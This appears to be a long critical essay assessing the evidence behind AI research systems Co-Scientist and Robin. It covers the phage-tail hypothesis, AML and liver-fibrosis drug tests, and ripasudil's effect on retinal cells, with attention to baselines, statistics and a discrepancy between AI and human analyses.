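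The BBC reported that the team had neither published nor shared its explanation. If so, Co-Scientist had no finished paper to copy. This is an advantage over the drug hypotheses, which could already appear in an overlooked paper.

### The dispute over the 2023 paper

One of the two papers that the researchers gave Co-Scientist was their own, from 2023, which reported that this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". David Gerard soon objected, in a headline on the site Pivot to AI, that Co-Scientist had solved the problem because it had received the team's "previous paper with the answer in it". *Google AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes Gerard, adds that two days seems rather slow for a system that had been given that paper.

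The 2023 paper contained most of the answer. Anyone who accepts that the elements steal tails, and knows that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect, is close to explaining that the elements turn up in many species because they steal more than one kind of tail. But according to *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion that quotes New Scientist's account, the researchers thought in 2023 that an element could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They discovered later that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The paper therefore gave Co-Scientist a strong clue, but also an assumption that pointed away from the answer.

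Penadés largely accepts the point about earlier clues. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and he credits the system with putting the bits together. By his own account, the hypothesis was a new link between published facts, which is the same grade of novelty as the proposal to use ripasudil for dry AMD. Gerard's headline goes too far, as do news stories in which an AI solves from scratch a problem that had taken scientists ten years.

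Comparing ten years with two days is misleading. The team spent much of the ten years discovering how these elements behave and running experiments that showed which explanation was right. Co-Scientist did no experiments, and it started with the 2023 paper, which came out of those years. It would be fairer to compare its hypotheses with what several phage biologists outside the team propose after two days with the same page and the same two papers.

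The other AI models failed on the same input, which counts somewhat against Gerard's view because it means the answer wasn't obvious from the papers. But one of them proposed a tail that works on several species. This suggests that the input steered the models towards tails, and that the remaining difficulty was to see that the elements could switch between tails.

According to New Scientist, Co-Scientist may have done this simply by overlooking the assumption that held the researchers back. Rejecting the assumption because the evidence for it was thin would have been good scientific judgement, but if the system never considered it, it was lucky that the assumption was wrong. On a problem where the assumption is correct, the same oversight would produce a hypothesis that any specialist could dismiss. Penadés's remark that Co-Scientist skipped the steps to its conclusion makes an oversight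 a little more likely. The records of the system's internal debates might settle the question, because they would show whether any agent discussed where the tails come from.

The framing of the question may also have helped, because the people who wrote the background page knew the answer. Even if they tried to give nothing away, they had to choose which facts to mention and which two papers to attach from everything published on phages and mobile DNA. A researcher who was still stuck might have attached a paper that led in the wrong direction, such as one on how bacteria exchange DNA through direct contact or how the elements insert themselves into a chromosome. Leaving out such papers makes the problem easier.

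To measure how much this mattered, the Imperial team could have run Co-Scientist again without the 2023 paper, and again with ten papers, eight of them irrelevant. It could also have asked a colleague who didn't know the answer to write the background page. If the system still ranked the right explanation first in most of these runs, the objection about clues would be much weaker. If it succeeded only with the original page and papers, the test would mainly show that Co-Scientist can take the last step when somebody has laid out the earlier ones. That would still be useful to a scientist stuck on the last step, although they wouldn't know which papers to attach.

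The test also covered only one problem. A system that solves one in five problems of this kind would have a 20% chance of passing a single test. More tests would be fairly easy to arrange, since thousands of laboratories have unpublished results. Twenty laboratories could each write down their question and seal their answer before the system starts. They would need to report every result, because otherwise readers would hear only about the successes.

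Co-Scientist's other four explanations may be better evidence of novelty than the one that matched. Penadés said that all four made sense, and that his team had never considered one of them and had begun to work on it. An idea that is new to a leading laboratory in the field is probably new to the literature. The answer also couldn't have been in the background page, because nobody knew whether the idea was right when Co-Scientist proposed it.

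## Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's drugs and targets

The Co-Scientist team tested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) on leukaemia cells, and a laboratory at Stanford University tested drugs for liver fibrosis on organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues. Some of the drugs worked in each set of tests. But the preprint's tests covered only eight drugs for AML and three targets for fibrosis, so the results depend heavily on luck and on how people picked the candidates.

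### From 2,300 drugs to five

The team started with 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, which make 75,900 possible pairs. It kept only pairs that received at least 4 points out of 5 in Co-Scientist's review and had a gene-dependency score of at least 0.99. A gene-dependency score estimates how likely cancer cells are to need a particular gene to survive. Researchers calculate it by disabling genes one at a time in laboratory-grown cells and seeing which cells stop growing.

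The second filter therefore uses data from an experiment much like the final test. If AML cells die when they lose a gene, a drug that blocks that gene's protein has a good chance of harming them too. Picking drugs at random after applying only this filter would probably give better results than picking at random from all 2,300.

A very high score can also be a warning sign, because some genes, such as those for copying DNA, are essential to nearly every cell. A drug that blocks their proteins may kill healthy bone marrow along with the leukaemia.

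Oncologists chose five of the top 30 candidates for AML, some of which already had supporting evidence in this disease. Three of the five reduced the viability of AML cells: binimetinib (a melanoma drug), pacritinib (a drug for the bone marrow disease myelofibrosis) and cerivastatin (a cholesterol drug). Binimetinib had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar (nM), or about three millionths of a gram per litre.

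Two of these three successes aren't very surprising, because binimetinib is a cancer drug and pacritinib treats a disease of the bone marrow, where AML starts. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, is more surprising, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 after patients died from muscle breakdown. So a drug's past approval doesn't guarantee that doctors could give it to leukaemia patients, who are often old and frail.

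### How to read a dose-response curve

An IC50 comes from a dose-response curve. The researcher puts the same number of cells into many small wells and adds the drug at rising concentrations. After a few days, a chemical that glows or changes colour in living cells shows roughly how many are left. The researcher divides each reading by the reading from untreated cells to get the viability, then plots it against the concentration. The points usually follow an S-shaped curve, which in the simplest case has this equation:

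Viability = 1 / (1 + (concentration / IC50)^h)

Viability is 50% at the IC50. The exponent h sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is 1, viability is 91% at a tenth of the IC50 and 9% at ten times the IC50.

This equation assumes that a high enough dose would kill every cell, but with many drugs the curve flattens before it reaches zero. A drug could have an IC50 of 7 nM and still leave 40% of the cells alive however high the dose, and a patient's leukaemia could grow back from those survivors. The bottom of the curve therefore matters as well as the IC50.

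A drug can also lower viability without killing any cells. Suppose that untreated cells double every day for three days, reaching eight times their starting number. A drug that stopped all division but killed no cells would leave one eighth as many cells as in the untreated sample. Viability would be 12.5%, and it would look as if most of the cells had died. For the same reason, fast-growing cells can seem more sensitive to a drug than slow-growing ones.

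The drug must also work at a concentration that doctors can safely reach in a patient. The Co-Scientist paper describes the effective concentrations as clinically applicable, but many drugs stick to proteins in the blood, which makes concentrations in a dish and in a patient harder to compare. If a patient's blood contains 1,000 nM of a drug and 97% of it sticks to proteins, only 30 nM is free to enter cells. A drug with an IC50 of 100 nM in a dish, where there is usually much less protein, may then do little in the patient.

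### One success among three less familiar drugs

The team also wanted candidates without earlier AML data. Experts chose three of Co-Scientist's proposals, and only KIRA6, the experimental compound that blocks the stress-response protein IRE1α, worked. The other two were nanvuranlat, which stops cells from taking in certain amino acids, and leflunomide, an arthritis drug.

Leflunomide may have failed because of the test rather than the hypothesis. The body converts it, mostly in the gut and liver, into teriflunomide, which produces most of the drug's effect. Leukaemia cells alone in a dish may convert much less of it. The test would also miss a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer, because the dish contains no immune system.

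KIRA6 reduced viability in all three cell lines the team tested, but its IC50 varied 63-fold among them (13, 517 and 817 nM). If each dose-response curve has a Hill coefficient (h) of 1, a dose of 13 nM would halve viability in the most sensitive line but lower it by less than 2% in the least sensitive. The 13 nM figure describes only one cell line, and a patient's leukaemia could resemble any of the three or none of them.

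#### Healthy cells

Almost any drug will kill cancer cells at a high enough dose, but a useful cancer drug also has to spare healthy cells. Researchers therefore compare a drug's IC50 in leukaemia cells with its IC50 in healthy cells. Clinical Laboratory International, citing the published paper, reports that KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells.

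The "up to" figure is the highest ratio, so it must come from the most sensitive leukaemia cells if the team compared every line with the same healthy cells. If the preprint's IC50s still hold in the published version, the healthy cells would have an IC50 of about 18 × 13, or 234 nM. This is lower than the IC50s of the other two leukaemia lines (517 and 817 nM), so KIRA6 would harm the healthy cells more than it would harm those lines. With h equal to 1, a dose that halved the viability of the healthy cells would reduce viability to about 5% in the most sensitive line, but only to 69% and 78% in the other two.

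This calculation would be wrong if the published article contains new measurements, but it shows why one best-case ratio isn't enough. Readers need to know the ratio for each cell line and which healthy cells the team used. The most relevant healthy cells are the bone marrow stem cells that make new blood, because damage to them limits the dose of many leukaemia drugs.

#### Other proteins that KIRA6 blocks

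Co-Scientist's hypothesis was that blocking IRE1α would harm AML cells. The experiment tested KIRA6, which blocks IRE1α but also acts on other proteins, so its effects on those proteins could have reduced the cells' viability instead.

KIRA6 works by occupying a pocket in IRE1α that normally holds ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. Hundreds of other human proteins, called kinases, have a similar pocket. *Regulatory Mechanisms of XBP1 in Tumorigenesis and Cancer Progression*, a review of this stress response in cancer, gives this similarity as the main reason selective drugs against the kinase part of IRE1α have been slow to develop.

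One of the other kinases is KIT, which passes on growth signals. Many AML cells carry KIT on their surface, and in some patients a KIT mutation helps drive the disease. According to *The unfolded protein response modulators GSK2606414 and KIRA6 are potent KIT inhibitors*, KIRA6 blocked KIT activation in melanoma cells, and did so even in cells without IRE1α. Researchers had assumed that KIRA6 would not affect KIT at concentrations below 1,000 nM.

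*IRE1α Is a Therapeutic Target for Cystic Fibrosis Airway Inflammation* cites some contrary evidence, a measurement in which KIRA6 bound KIT only weakly, occupying half of the KIT molecules at 10,800 nM. If that figure is right, 13 nM of KIRA6 would occupy about 0.1% of them, far too few to explain the result in the most sensitive AML line. Measurements on isolated proteins often disagree with those on living cells, and these two are hard to reconcile without testing KIT in the AML cells themselves.

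There are other candidates besides KIT. KIRA6 also inhibits LYN and FYN, two related kinases that help control immune cells, though *KIRA6 is an Effective and Versatile Mast Cell Inhibitor of IgE‐mediated Activation* finds that the concentrations needed differ considerably. In *Stress-induced inflammation evoked by immunogenic cell death*, 1,000 nM of KIRA6 still blocked an inflammatory signal in melanoma cells that lacked IRE1α, and the paper traces the effect to a protein called HSP60. *The IRE1α Inhibitor KIRA6 Blocks Leukotriene Biosynthesis in Human Phagocytes* reports a similar result in MM6 cells, which came from a patient with a form of AML. KIRA6 stopped these cells from making inflammatory molecules even when they had very little IRE1α, while another IRE1α inhibitor had no significant effect.

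None of these experiments shows that KIRA6 kills AML cells through another protein. They mostly measured signalling or inflammation, and the HSP60 experiment used KIRA6 at a concentration above all three IC50s. But they do make the explanation uncertain, especially for the cell lines with IC50s of 517 and 817 nM. In *Unique compound with anti-allergic action*, KIRA6 did not affect the viability of the immune cells, which is mild evidence against general toxicity to cells.

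Which protein KIRA6 acts through matters for judging Co-Scientist. If it works through KIT or LYN rather than IRE1α, Co-Scientist named a compound that works but gave the wrong mechanism. A company that relied on that mechanism might spend years developing a drug that targets IRE1α more selectively and lose the useful effect.

Two fairly simple experiments could test whether KIRA6 harms AML cells by inhibiting IRE1α. The team could remove IRE1α from the cells and see whether KIRA6 still harms them, or it could test KIRA8, a related IRE1α inhibitor that did not share KIRA6's effect on allergic reactions in the *Unique compound* study. If KIRA8 harmed AML cells at similarly low concentrations, the IRE1α explanation would be much more plausible.

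### Small hit rates and the missing comparison

Three hits among five drugs and one among three reveal little about how often Co-Scientist's proposals work. For three of five, the lower limit of the exact 95% interval is about 15%, because at that rate a team would get three or more hits only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 95%. For one of three, the interval runs from about 1% to 91%. (The exact method is more cautious than the Wilson method, so its intervals are wider.)

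The results also don't show that Co-Scientist does worse with less familiar drugs. If four of the eight drugs worked and the two lists were equally good, the first list would have three or more of the four hits half of the time by chance.

The bigger problem is that the team gives no hit rate for other drugs in the same test, so these results have no baseline. The table shows the probability of doing at least as well as Co-Scientist at different background hit rates.

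| Background hit rate | Three or more hits in five | One or more hits in three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 27% |
| 30% | 16% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |

The single success with KIRA6 would be unremarkable even at a background rate of 10%. The first list could be good evidence or almost none, depending on the background rate, which the team could have measured.

Large drug screens are one place to look for this number. The Broad Institute's PRISM project, for example, has tested thousands of drugs, not chosen for any one disease, on hundreds of cancer cell lines. But such screens don't give a single background rate, because more drugs count as hits at higher doses or when a drug only has to work in one of several cell lines. If a random drug has a 20% chance of working in each of three lines, and the lines respond independently, it has a 49% chance of working in at least one.

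The comparison drugs also have to be similar to those on the list. Cancer drugs kill cancer cells more often than antibiotics do, so a list that includes a cancer drug such as binimetinib should do better than a random sample of all medicines. A fair background rate for the first AML list would come from testing drugs that passed the same gene-dependency filter, in the same cells and at the same doses.

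The simplest solution would have been to test such drugs alongside Co-Scientist's. If 60% of the system's picks work and 20% of the others do, the team would need about 23 drugs in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. This isn't many for a test that uses small wells on a plastic plate. The team already had a list of 30 candidates, including the oncologists' five favourites, and could have tested them all against 30 other drugs.

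### Drug combinations

Nature Asia reports only that both the single drugs and the combinations in the published paper were "potentially beneficial" in cell lines. The team fairly describes its cell experiments as a first check on whether a candidate is viable.

Doctors usually treat AML with several drugs, so it makes sense to look for combinations. Suppose one drug alone leaves 60% of the cells alive and another leaves 50%. If they act independently, the pair should leave 30%. By one common definition, the drugs are synergistic if clearly fewer than 30% of the cells survive, and antagonistic if clearly more do.

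Erdal Toprak's laboratory tested 105 clinically relevant drug pairs in six genetically different AML cell lines. OncoDaily's *Erdal Toprak* reports that synergy and antagonism were both common, but the same pair rarely had the same effect across the lines. A mutation in the IDH2 gene could turn a synergistic pair into an antagonistic one.

If a drug pair from Co-Scientist were synergistic in only one or two cell lines, that would therefore be weak evidence that the system had found something special. Stronger evidence would be synergy in many lines for its pairs, or a correct prediction, made in advance, of which mutations make a pair work. The right baseline would again be other pairs of AML drugs tested in the same cells.

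### Two of three targets for liver fibrosis

For liver fibrosis, the scientists chose three of Co-Scientist's 15 hypotheses, each with a different epigenetic target. The targets were histone deacetylases (HDACs), which pack DNA more tightly; BRD4, which helps cells read genes; and DNMT1, which copies chemical marks on DNA when a cell divides. The Co-Scientist team reports that it tested four drugs, and that those for two of the "three novel epigenetic targets" reduced signs of fibrosis without toxic effects. Nothing tested against the third target did.

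Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments in more detail in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, with five drugs for these targets instead of four. They grew liver organoids from human stem cells, starting with 10,000 liver precursor cells in each tiny well. They had altered the stem cells so that any cell making collagen, the main material in scars, also made a fluorescent protein. On day 13 they added TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring, alone or with a drug, and tracked the fluorescence over the following days and weeks. They also counted the cells, using a dye that marks nuclei, because a drug that killed cells would reduce the fluorescence too.

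Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented the fibrosis at a dose that didn't harm the organoids. All three BRD4 drugs did too. The DNMT1 drug was toxic and did not reduce fibrosis.

HDAC and BRD4 drugs change how cells read genes, so they could have dimmed the fluorescent protein without reducing the scar tissue much. Guan and colleagues checked for this by staining the organoids for collagen directly. The stain also showed less scar material, so the result is much stronger than it would be with the fluorescence measurement alone.

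#### The targets a scientist chose

Unlike the AML tests, this study includes a human comparison. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led it, picked two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, but neither drug for these targets reduced fibrosis. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) presents this as a contest, with two successes out of three for Co-Scientist and none out of two for Peltz.

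The comparison was worth running, but it is far too small to show that Co-Scientist picks better targets. Two of the five targets worked, and both were among the three that Co-Scientist picked. There are ten ways to choose two targets from five, and three of them include only Co-Scientist's picks. So if the two sets of picks were equally good, both successes would still be Co-Scientist's 30% of the time.

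Peltz and Co-Scientist also had different tasks. According to Google DeepMind, Peltz chose targets by their prominence in the fibrosis literature, which is reasonable but may not produce the targets an expert considers most promising. He had one drug for each target, while BRD4 had three. All three worked, so the extra drugs didn't affect the result here, but a target with only one drug can fail because the drug is poor. Scientists had also chosen Co-Scientist's three targets from 15, so human judgement contributed to both sets of targets.

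The other drugs in the study provide a somewhat better baseline. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs, and four of the five for Co-Scientist's targets worked. The paper reports clear effects for three of the other 20, and the laboratory already knew from earlier experiments that those three worked in its organoids. An earlier version of the study, *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025), covered only 14 drugs and had the same result for Co-Scientist's targets.

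If each of Co-Scientist's three targets had a 15% chance of success (3 out of 20), two or more would succeed about 6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, and more so than the AML experiments. But the 20 drugs weren't a random sample, and other groups had already found that vorinostat reduced fibrosis in rodents and made the scar-forming cells less active in a dish. An expert who knew those papers would have given it much better odds than 15%.

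The study includes images of 16,333 organoids and gene activity from 613,826 cells. This much data makes the measurement for each drug fairly precise, but the comparison between Co-Scientist and Peltz still covers only five targets.

#### What the 91% refers to

Google DeepMind writes that vorinostat "blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The 91% refers to the number of genes with changes in nearby DNA, not the amount of scarring. TGFβ changed how open the DNA was near 636 genes, and with vorinostat that number was 91% lower.

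Co-Scientist had suggested this type of measurement, and the result fits the hypothesis that changes in DNA packaging contribute to fibrosis. But a drug that blocks the receptor for TGFβ removed all of the changes, even though it doesn't act directly on DNA packaging, so the changes could be partly a result of the scarring signal instead of a cause of the scarring. A BRD4 drug removed only 43% of the changes and still prevented fibrosis, so a drug that removes more of them isn't necessarily a better treatment.

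#### From organoids to patients

Guan and colleagues added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether a drug could prevent scarring. Patients usually learn they have liver fibrosis after scars have formed, and a drug that prevents new scars may do little for existing ones. The organoids were also still developing, and both vorinostat and the BRD4 drugs push immature cells to specialise. Some of the benefit may come from keeping immature cells from becoming scar-forming cells, which would matter less in an adult liver.

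The organoids also lack immune cells, which play a large part in liver disease and which Guan and colleagues want to add. The result for EZH2 shows why this could matter. Peltz chose EZH2 partly because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, but the one he tested failed in the organoids. Either the mouse results don't apply to human livers or the organoids lack something the drug needs. If the organoids do lack something, EZH2 may have been a better choice than its score suggests, and Co-Scientist's successes are also less certain.

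Twelve of the paper's 21 authors work for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The seven people who produced the experimental data do not, which gives some protection against bias, but another laboratory should still repeat the work. That laboratory could use stem cells from several donors and add vorinostat a week or two after TGFβ, once the scars have formed.

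## Robin's experiments on retinal cells

The FutureHouse team tested the drugs Robin proposed in two rounds, so the second list could draw on results from the first. The team picked out a drug that blocks the enzyme ROCK in each round, Y-27632 in the first and ripasudil in the second. Both seem to increase phagocytosis in retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells. The size of ripasudil's effect is less clear, because two analyses in the 2025 preprint give results that differ more than fourfold.

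### Two rounds of drugs

Robin considered ten cell tests, each based on a different possible cause of dry AMD, and chose one that measures phagocytosis. Its AI judge had instructions to favour tests that are simple, quick and close to the biology of the disease. Robin then proposed 30 drugs, which the judge ranked.

According to Ghareeb and colleagues, people tested the top five candidates: exendin-4 (a diabetes drug), fingolimod (a multiple sclerosis drug), the protein MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of two compounds, AICAR and TUDCA. The combination is odd because Robin's instructions asked for single drugs only. If a combination works, researchers need another experiment to find out which compound was responsible.

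Y-27632, a laboratory compound that doctors don't prescribe, stood out in the first round, increasing phagocytosis nearly twofold, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632 and used the first-round results to write a new list of drugs. The team tested ten of them, and ripasudil did best.

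The result for Y-27632 is credible partly because earlier studies had also found it. The first round reproduced a known effect in a new set-up, which suggests that the test works, though the idea may be less novel.

### How the test works

Robin had suggested using either RPE cells from patients or ARPE-19, a cell line derived from a 19-year-old donor. The team chose ARPE-19, which is cheap and easy to grow. But ARPE-19 cells are young and healthy, and dry AMD is a disease of old age. A drug that speeds up phagocytosis in healthy cells may not restore it in cells where it is failing.

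The team put 10,000 cells in each well of a plastic plate. Once the cells covered the bottom of the well, the team let them mature for another seven days. The cells then spent one hour with a drug before the team added fluorescent particles and gave the cells three hours to swallow them. The particles carry pHrodo, a dye that lights up in acid, so they glow once they have been swallowed and reach an acidic compartment of the cell called the lysosome. Particles that only stick to the outside of a cell stay dark.

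The researchers then detached the cells and ran them through a flow cytometer, a machine that sends cells past lasers one at a time. The light a cell scatters indicates its size and graininess, and the glow from the pHrodo dye indicates how much the cell has swallowed. Another dye, DAPI, marks dead cells. Before averaging the glow, the analyst draws boundaries, known as gates, on plots of these measurements to exclude debris, dead cells and cells stuck together.

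The gates matter because a few very bright readings can change the average a lot. Suppose 95 of 100 readings from a drug-treated well are at 100 units, the same as in the control, and the other five come from clumps at 2,000 units. The average is then 195, which makes the drug seem to have nearly doubled phagocytosis. If the analyst excludes the clumps, the average falls to 100 and the apparent effect disappears.

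A drug can also change the average by killing cells. Every well got about the same number of particles, so if a drug killed half the cells, each surviving cell would have twice as many particles available. The human analysis included a cell count for each condition, which can reveal this problem. The instructions for Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, didn't include one.

#### Many drugs and one control

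Comparing many drugs with one solvent control raises the chance of a false positive. If ten useless drugs each have an independent 5% chance of looking effective, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. *Dunnett's test* sets a stricter threshold for each drug, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole set at 5%. Because it accounts for the drugs sharing the same control wells, it is slightly less strict than dividing 5% by the number of drugs. The human analyst used Dunnett's test, and the team recommended it in their instructions to Finch.

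Dunnett's test compares each drug only with the solvent, so it can't establish that ripasudil is better than Y-27632.

The test also needs independent measurements. Ghareeb and colleagues recorded at least 4,000 readings per well to ensure adequate statistical power, but all the cells in a well share a dose, a place on the plate and any pipetting errors. Thousands of readings make the average for that well precise but don't show how much results vary between wells. Ghareeb and colleagues don't state in the methods section how many wells each drug had, or whether they repeated either round on another day.

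### Bacterial particles instead of retinal debris

Robin proposed feeding the cells photoreceptor outer segments, the parts of the eye's light-sensing cells that RPE cells swallow every day. The FutureHouse team used pHrodo particles instead because those were available. According to the preprint's methods section, these were particles of the bacterium *E. coli*, although they are called beads in most of the preprint.

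RPE cells use one type of surface receptor to bind outer segments and another, MerTK, to trigger swallowing. Bacterial particles have a different surface, so the cells may take them up by another route. The test could therefore miss a drug that helps RPE cells recognise outer segments, and it could pick out a drug that makes them swallow more of everything. Using bacterial particles instead of outer segments also makes MFGE8 a slightly awkward positive control, since in the eye it normally links outer segments to a receptor on the RPE cell.

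This is less of a problem for ROCK inhibitors than for many other drugs. They act on the cell's internal skeleton, which has to move whatever the cell is swallowing, and Mao and Finnemann's RPE cells did not need the receptor MerTK. The effect of Y-27632 and ripasudil would therefore probably carry over to outer segments, though no experiment in the preprint tests this.

A bigger limitation is that bacterial particles show little about what happens after the cell swallows the debris. Outer segments are rich in fats, and an RPE cell has to digest them and dispose of the remains for a lifetime. In dry AMD, fatty deposits build up beneath the RPE cells. The pHrodo signal shows that a particle has reached an acidic compartment, but not that the cell has broken it down. If ageing RPE cells already have trouble digesting what they swallow, a drug that makes them swallow more could conceivably make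 things worse.

The dye also glows more brightly in stronger acid, so a drug that made lysosomes more acidic would raise the signal even if the cells swallowed no more particles. Adding a second dye that glows regardless of acidity to the particles would separate the two effects. The team could also have measured digestion by giving the cells labelled outer segments for a few hours, washing away any they hadn't swallowed and following the cells for several days.

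### How large was ripasudil's effect?

The preprint's main text gives Finch's 7.5-fold figure for ripasudil and mentions the human analyst's 1.75-fold only in brackets. An increase of 650% and one of 75% are very different results. The later reports give a much lower figure for Robin's analysis:

| Drug | Source | Robin's analysis | Human analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripasudil | Ghareeb and colleagues, 2025 preprint | 7.5-fold | 1.75-fold |
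| Ripasudil | *Put the Lab in the Loop* | 1.89-fold | 1.75-fold |
| Y-27632, first round | *Put the Lab in the Loop* | nearly 2-fold | nearly 2-fold |

Clinical Laboratory International quotes the same 1.89 figure from the *Nature* paper, but neither article explains the change. The human result stayed at 1.75, which suggests that the published paper uses the same measurements with a new analysis by Finch.

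The preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy either. It calls the two analyses similar, except that the human analyst used cells without particles to subtract the background signal, which "proved minimal". Subtracting a background would have raised the human figure, not lowered it. For example, if the control reads 200 units and the drug 350, the ratio is 1.75, but subtracting 50 from each raises it to 2.

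However, the figure captions describe the background as "gated out", which could mean that the analyst dropped cells with no signal above the background. This could lower the ratio if the drug mainly increased the share of cells that swallowed anything. The preprint doesn't report how many cells this step removed, so readers can't check whether it explains any of the gap.

The best available estimate of ripasudil's effect is between 1.75 and 1.89, because the human analysis and the published Robin analysis roughly agree. That is still a useful effect for a drug in a first test. But 7.5 was the preprint's most striking number, and a reader who missed the text in brackets would have greatly overestimated the drug's effect.

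The discrepancy also shows a risk of automating the whole cycle. Robin uses its analysis of one round to propose drugs for the next, so an inflated result would lead it to propose more drugs of the same kind. The preprint reports no third round of drugs, so the 7.5 figure could not have had this effect. A person would need to check the numbers between rounds, which would lose some of the speed gained by automation.

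### Why repeated runs can share an error

Because Finch's results vary from run to run, Robin can combine several runs into a consensus. For the gene-activity experiment, the preprint shows the combined findings of eight runs and reports that in more than half of the runs, Finch identified the same genes as significantly changed.

This works well against random mistakes. If each run has a 20% chance of wrongly including a certain gene, and the runs err independently, the chance that at least five of eight include it is about 1%.

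But all the runs use the same agent, instructions and files, so they will share some mistakes. Finch's instructions for the phagocytosis data specified which control well to use for setting the gates, warned against a strict gate for single cells, and called for using the solvent control to correct for differences between plates. Any of these choices can affect every run if it suits the data badly. If the file that matches wells with drugs contains an error, every run will attribute results to the wrong drug. In the gene-activity experiment, a person processed the raw sequences before Finch received them, so a mistake at that stage would affect all eight runs.

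Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on instructions written by experts. They don't say whether the 7.5-fold figure came from a single run or a consensus of several. If it came from a single run, combining several might have caught the problem. If it was a consensus, the runs probably shared an error, or at least a choice the human analyst didn't make. The team could have settled this by publishing the ripasudil figure from each run. Readers could also have used the spread to judge how much to trust Finch on data nobody has analysed by hand.

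The human analysis is a stronger check than another Finch run because a person set the gates separately. Both analyses start from the same cells, so detecting a problem in the wells themselves, such as a wrong dose, would require a new experiment.

Outsiders initially had limited means to repeat the analysis, because the data-analysis part of Robin required access to a closed test version of FutureHouse's platform, according to Ghareeb and colleagues' instructions for the code. The code came with example results for ten diseases but not for dry AMD, though a separate notebook contains a full example run with the paper's settings. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, has since become available under an open licence, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*. The preprint's data availability statement covers code and sample runs but doesn't mention the raw flow cytometry files, which another analyst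 would need to investigate the 7.5 figure.

### Ripasudil and Y-27632 at different doses

Ghareeb and colleagues tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar (μM) and Y-27632 at 20 μM. The doses differed as well as the drugs, which weakens the claim that Robin refined its hypotheses between rounds.

A fivefold difference in dose can easily make one of two equally good drugs look clearly better. Suppose both drugs can at most double phagocytosis and produce half of this increase at 20 μM. With a simple dose-response curve, the drug tested at 20 μM would raise phagocytosis 1.5-fold, and the one tested at 100 μM would raise it 1.83-fold.

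Ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 looks small in the revised figures. Y-27632 raised phagocytosis nearly twofold in the first round, and ripasudil raised it 1.89-fold in the second. Results from different rounds are hard to compare because cells and plates vary from day to day, and Clinical Laboratory International reports that ripasudil still outperformed Y-27632 in the published paper. Even so, the evidence that the second round improved on the first was much stronger when ripasudil seemed to have a 7.5-fold effect. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. Testing six doses of each drug on the same plates would have been enough for a first answer.

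The team set doses by looking up concentrations that other researchers had used in cell cultures and taking the highest when it found several. This makes sense for a first screen, because a drug at too low a dose will fail even if the hypothesis is right. But the dose for Y-27632 came from a study of cells from the surface of the eye, and the dose for ripasudil came from a laboratory study of glaucoma caused by inflammation, so neither was necessarily the best dose for RPE cells.

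High doses also make it harder to know why a drug works. Ripasudil blocks isolated ROCK at concentrations well below 1 μM, so at 100 μM it may block other enzymes too. KIRA6 posed the same problem in leukaemia cells. The result for Y-27632, a chemically different compound, makes ROCK the most likely explanation, but a test of ripasudil at 1 μM would be more convincing.

The doses of other drugs on the list may have been too high for a fair test. The preprint lists resveratrol at 16 millimolar and siponimod at 10 millimolar, 10,000 times the concentration it gives for fingolimod, a drug closely related to siponimod. These figures may be misprints. If they are correct, a failure would be poor evidence against either drug, because few cells tolerate drugs at such high concentrations.

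The short, four-hour exposure also favours ROCK inhibitors over some of their competitors, so ripasudil's first place partly reflects the choice of test. ROCK inhibitors can change a cell's skeleton within minutes, whereas drugs that work by switching genes on or off, including vorinostat, one of the compounds tested, often need many hours.

### Twenty-one compounds

The preprint's table of doses lists 21 compounds, but its text accounts for only 16. The five candidates in the first round contain six compounds, because one candidate combines two, and the second round adds ten.

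In their 2025 announcement, Rodriques and colleagues write that the team tested ten of Robin's first-round candidates, but the preprint mentions five. If one of the ten was the combination of AICAR and TUDCA, they would contain 11 compounds, and the ten from the second round would bring the total to exactly 21. Neither document confirms this explanation.

The hit rate depends on how many candidates the team tested. Besides the positive control, MFGE8, FutureHouse's accounts of the preprint and the published paper highlight three successful compounds: Y-27632, ripasudil and KL001, the experimental compound that acts on the cell's daily rhythm. The team tested either 14 or 19 candidates other than MFGE8, so three hits would be 21% or 16%. Both figures are rough because other compounds may have had smaller effects that these accounts don't highlight.

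Two of the three hits, Y-27632 and ripasudil, block the same enzyme, ROCK. Once Y-27632 had worked, another ROCK inhibitor was likely to work too, so ripasudil's success isn't an independent test of Robin's choice of drugs. The three hits are more fairly counted as two successful mechanisms.

### The rise in ABCA1

After the first round, Robin recommended RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is by counting the RNA copies cells have made of it. The team repeated the phagocytosis experiment with Y-27632 and compared treated with untreated cells. The treated cells had about three times as much RNA from the gene ABCA1.

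The ABCA1 protein pumps cholesterol and other fats out of cells. This finding is attractive for dry AMD because a drug that helps RPE cells both take in debris and export the fatty remains would address the worry about overloading them.

The evidence for the rise itself is strong. Finch calculated a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸³ after correcting for the number of genes, so random variation between these samples is a very poor explanation. The human analysis of the sequencing data gave similar results overall. But the comparison used only six samples, and a tiny p-value can't show that the rise would also occur in cells from another donor.

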